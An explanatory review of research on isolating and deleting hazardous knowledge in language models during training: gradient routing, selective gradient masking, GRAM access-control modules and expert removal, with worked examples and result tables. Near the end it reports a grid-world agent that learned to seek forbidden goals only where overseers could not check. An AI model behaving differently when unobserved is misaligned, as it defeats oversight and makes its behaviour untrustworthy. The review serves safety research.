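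Searches have improved since then, but most still stop once they find one set of components that works, so they can miss others that also give the model access to the knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) takes the view that models are not organised in a way that suits precise removal of knowledge after training, and proposes filtering individual tokens out of the training data instead.

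Some work in 2025 avoided the search by directing unwanted material to known parts of the network. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes two examples. Ghosal and colleagues controlled which MLP weights learned from each training example, so that memorised examples were stored in known locations. Schoepf and colleagues added new neurons to a finished model and repeatedly redirected the unwanted knowledge into them. The second method still worked when users had identified only half of the harmful examples.

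### Gradient routing

Cloud and colleagues' method, gradient routing, controls which weights learn from which data. During the backward pass, it multiplies the slopes of the loss by a mask:

routed slope at v = sum over every value u that v feeds into of [α × (routed slope at u) × (how fast u changes with v)]

The developer chooses α for each connection and each piece of text. Setting α to 1 everywhere gives ordinary training, while setting it to 0 on a connection means that upstream weights are not updated through it. The forward calculation does not change, so the whole network is still used to predict the text.

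To remove knowledge, the researchers used gradient routing in three steps, which they call Expand, Route, Ablate:

1. Add extra neurons to some layers of an untrained model.
2. Train the model on everything. On text labelled as hazardous, let the extra neurons learn normally, but reduce or block learning in the original neurons of those layers.
3. Delete the extra neurons, then train briefly on ordinary text to repair the damage.

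Suppose a network's output on hazardous text is r + f, where r is a general weight and f is a designated one, and the perfect output is 1. Each example moves every weight that can learn from it by half the remaining error. The network sees two labelled examples, then one that the labelling missed:

| After | r | f | Output | Output if f is deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
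| First labelled example | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second labelled example | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Unlabelled example | 0.125 | 0.875 | 1 | 0.125 |

The unlabelled example updates both weights, but f has already removed most of the error, so r changes little. Further unlabelled examples don't change r, because no error is left. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption.

Data filtering, the main alternative, removes the labelled examples before training. It works perfectly if the labels are perfect, but each hazardous text it misses trains the general weights at full strength. With filtering, the missed example would produce an error of 1 and move r to 0.5, and a second would move it to 0.75.

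In this example, absorption requires two things. First, f has to learn from labelled text before the unlabelled text arrives. Otherwise r and f would each move to 0.5, and r would stay there after f was deleted. Second, f has to be switched on when the unlabelled text arrives, or it can't reduce the error. This fits the finding that DEMix, an older design that gives each kind of text its own module and runs only one at a time, showed no absorption.

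### Evidence for absorption

In a 303-million-weight model, Cloud and colleagues routed all learning about the word "California" through a single number in the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, that number was also associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had not routed any of these words.

They then tested removal on a 28-million-weight model trained on children's stories, targeting the fifth of the stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland. When some of these stories lacked labels, gradient routing removed more of the topic than filtering did, and the removal withstood retraining better, but filtering was the most robust when the labels were complete. Gradient routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew as more text was routed.

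The largest test used a model with 0.7 billion weights. The researchers routed just 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. The table shows the loss, where higher means worse predictions. The last column gives the loss after a short repair on ordinary text and a small amount of retraining on biology.

| Text | Before deletion | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
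|---|---|---|---|
| Biology linked to hazards | 2.60 | 4.28 | 2.78 |
| The same, ignoring the 20 tokens | 2.57 | 4.21 | 2.74 |
| Ordinary web text | 2.93 | 4.86 | 2.96 |

The second row is good evidence for absorption, since the model got worse at biology well beyond the routed words. But the deletion itself harmed ordinary text slightly more than biology, and the removal looks specific to biology only after the repair. The designated neurons must therefore have contributed a good deal to the model's general ability too.

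### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues dealt with this problem in December 2025. Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the unwanted knowledge, and divides the training text into three streams:

| Text | Reserved weights while predicting | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | On | Reserved only |
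| Unlabelled or uncertain | On | All |
| Labelled as harmless | Off | General only |

The third stream trains the general weights to work without the reserved ones, so that deleting the reserved weights does less damage. The method masks the weight gradients after an ordinary backward pass. The earlier version masked activation gradients, which disturbed learning in the rest of the network and still let some general weights learn from the unwanted text.

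The first test used a 64-million-weight model and stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. The reserved part was small, with one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer. To see how well the method tolerates missing labels, the researchers moved some of the Spanish text into the unlabelled stream. They defined leakage as

leakage = (Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens in training)

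When a fifth of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was about 0.7%. By the same definition, filtering always has a leakage of 100%. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, which is encouraging, although all of these models are tiny.

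This test put the missed text in the unlabelled stream, where absorption can work. If a classifier confidently labelled hazardous text as harmless, the reserved weights would be off and the general weights would learn from it at full strength. A developer should therefore put doubtful text in the unlabelled stream.

In the second, more realistic test, a 254-million-weight model was trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the target and labels from Wikipedia's own topic classifier. Selective gradient masking was compared with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. For any given level of general knowledge, masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did. It reduced general ability by as much as cutting the training computation by about 5% would.

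They then measured how much further training it took for each model to get back to the biology loss of a model trained on everything:

| Method | Training steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Models trained on filtered data are the baseline here because any model can learn biology with enough training on it. Fast relearning suggests hidden knowledge only when a model relearns much faster than one that never saw the material. A model treated with RMU relearns about seven times faster than the strictly filtered model, while one trained with selective gradient masking resists relearning as well as the strictly filtered model does. Part of the masked model's resistance comes from being slightly weaker overall. When a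 weakly filtered model's training was stopped at the same level of general knowledge, the masked model's advantage over it disappeared in the later stages of relearning.

Biology on Wikipedia is also an easier target than actual hazardous knowledge. It made up almost 4% of the training text, probably far more than dangerous material would. The models were too small for tests such as WMDP to be meaningful, so all of these results concern how well the models predict text. Removing knowledge also doesn't protect against a user who supplies the missing information in the prompt.

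### Modules that a developer can switch off

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once and to models with up to 5 billion weights. Its method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small group of neurons to every MLP layer for each sensitive subject. A developer could leave the virology module on for a vetted laboratory and delete it for everyone else.

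Text about a subject always trains that subject's module, and some of the time it also trains the general weights. This happened 30% of the time in one experiment and 50% in another. A higher percentage makes the model better at the subject while the module is on, but leaves more knowledge of the subject in the model when the module is off.

They scored each model with a compute ratio:

compute ratio = (training steps an ordinary model needs to match this model's loss) / (training steps in the ordinary model's full run)

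A ratio of 0.5 means that the model predicts a kind of text as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training. In a 26-million-weight model trained on children's stories, the ratios were close to those of separate models trained on filtered data:

| Stories | Filtering | GRAM |
|---|---|---|
| General topics | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Sensitive topics left on | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| One topic removed (deadlines) | 0.65 | 0.61 |

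The filtered model still scored 0.65 on a topic absent from its training data, because most of what a model needs to predict a story about a deadline also appears in other stories. Methods of this kind cannot remove what a model can infer from the rest of its training data.

The next test used an 800-million-weight model and real text on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Each subject had about 40 million tokens, compared with 16 billion of general text. Deleting a subject's module removed the ability about as well as filtering that subject out of the training data. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, says the deletion did not degrade general performance. It also withstood malicious fine-tuning about as well as filtering did. When the ability was instead removed with MaxEnt, an unlearning method for finished models, fine-tuning restored it almost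 completely.

Roland and colleagues found that a simpler method, which trains a model on filtered data and then trains a separate adapter for each subject, did about as well as GRAM in the main tests. GRAM did better when all four modules were on together and when half of the training text had no labels. With half the text unlabelled, GRAM also beat filtering.

As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights, those without virology fell further behind ordinary models of the same size, whether the method was GRAM, adapters or filtering. But the larger models were still better at virology than the smaller ones, so a large model could still exceed a fixed level of danger after its virology module was deleted.

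### What assigned places require

Assigning hazardous knowledge a place during training avoids most of the difficulties of searching for distributed knowledge afterwards. Developers don't have to find thousands of weights that also serve other functions, because training discourages that sharing. Backup copies are less likely to form in the general weights, because those weights have little left to learn once the reserved weights have learned the material. Developers still have to delete the reserved weights and test the result.

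In exchange, the developer has to decide what to isolate before the most expensive part of training, and label at least some of it. Cloud and colleagues found that their results depended heavily on which text they routed, where they routed it and how strongly. They also point out that general biology contains much of the knowledge needed for biological weapons, so removing the weapons knowledge may unavoidably damage the model's knowledge of biology.

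This effort is more worthwhile for a developer who wants both versions of a model. The forum essay *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* lists flexible access control and tolerance of wrong labels among the reasons to prefer routing. Four GRAM modules give sixteen combinations from one training run, whereas filtering would need sixteen runs. It isn't yet clear how to train such a model to follow instructions, as every chatbot must. Anthropic has not used GRAM in its production models.

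Behaviours are harder to label than subjects, but Cloud and colleagues tried gradient routing on one case. They trained a small agent to move around a grid with two kinds of goal square, a diamond that they wanted it to reach and a ghost that they didn't. They could see which kind it had reached in only some episodes, and the agent could tell in advance which squares they could check. Ordinary reward training taught it to avoid ghosts when they could check and seek them out when they couldn't. Gradient routing concentrated the two behaviours in separate modules, and with only the diamond module in use, the agent behaved well even on squares they couldn't check. When they could check 5% of squares, this worked about as well as other methods did with six times as many.

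That is a more promising way to separate an agent's goals than the 2022 proposal to find and freeze them, because it needs no search. But it relied on a designer who knew both goals in advance and could sometimes see which one the agent was pursuing. It also works only if the agent behaves sensibly after the unwanted module is turned off, which the researchers don't expect in general.

Developers can't reserve weights during training for a behaviour they don't expect. Those who first saw emergent misalignment, for example, had no reason to reserve weights for it. For such behaviours, and for every model that already exists, developers can only search for the weights responsible or move the knowledge after training.

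*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes a way to move hazardous knowledge in a mixture-of-experts model into chosen target experts, which can then be removed. During continued training, hazardous text updates only the target experts, and general text updates only the others, with the target experts switched off. The hope is that the hazardous knowledge in the other experts will fade because training no longer reinforces it. But the attention layers, and any experts that process every token, stay frozen throughout, so any hazardous knowledge they hold will remain after the target experts are removed.
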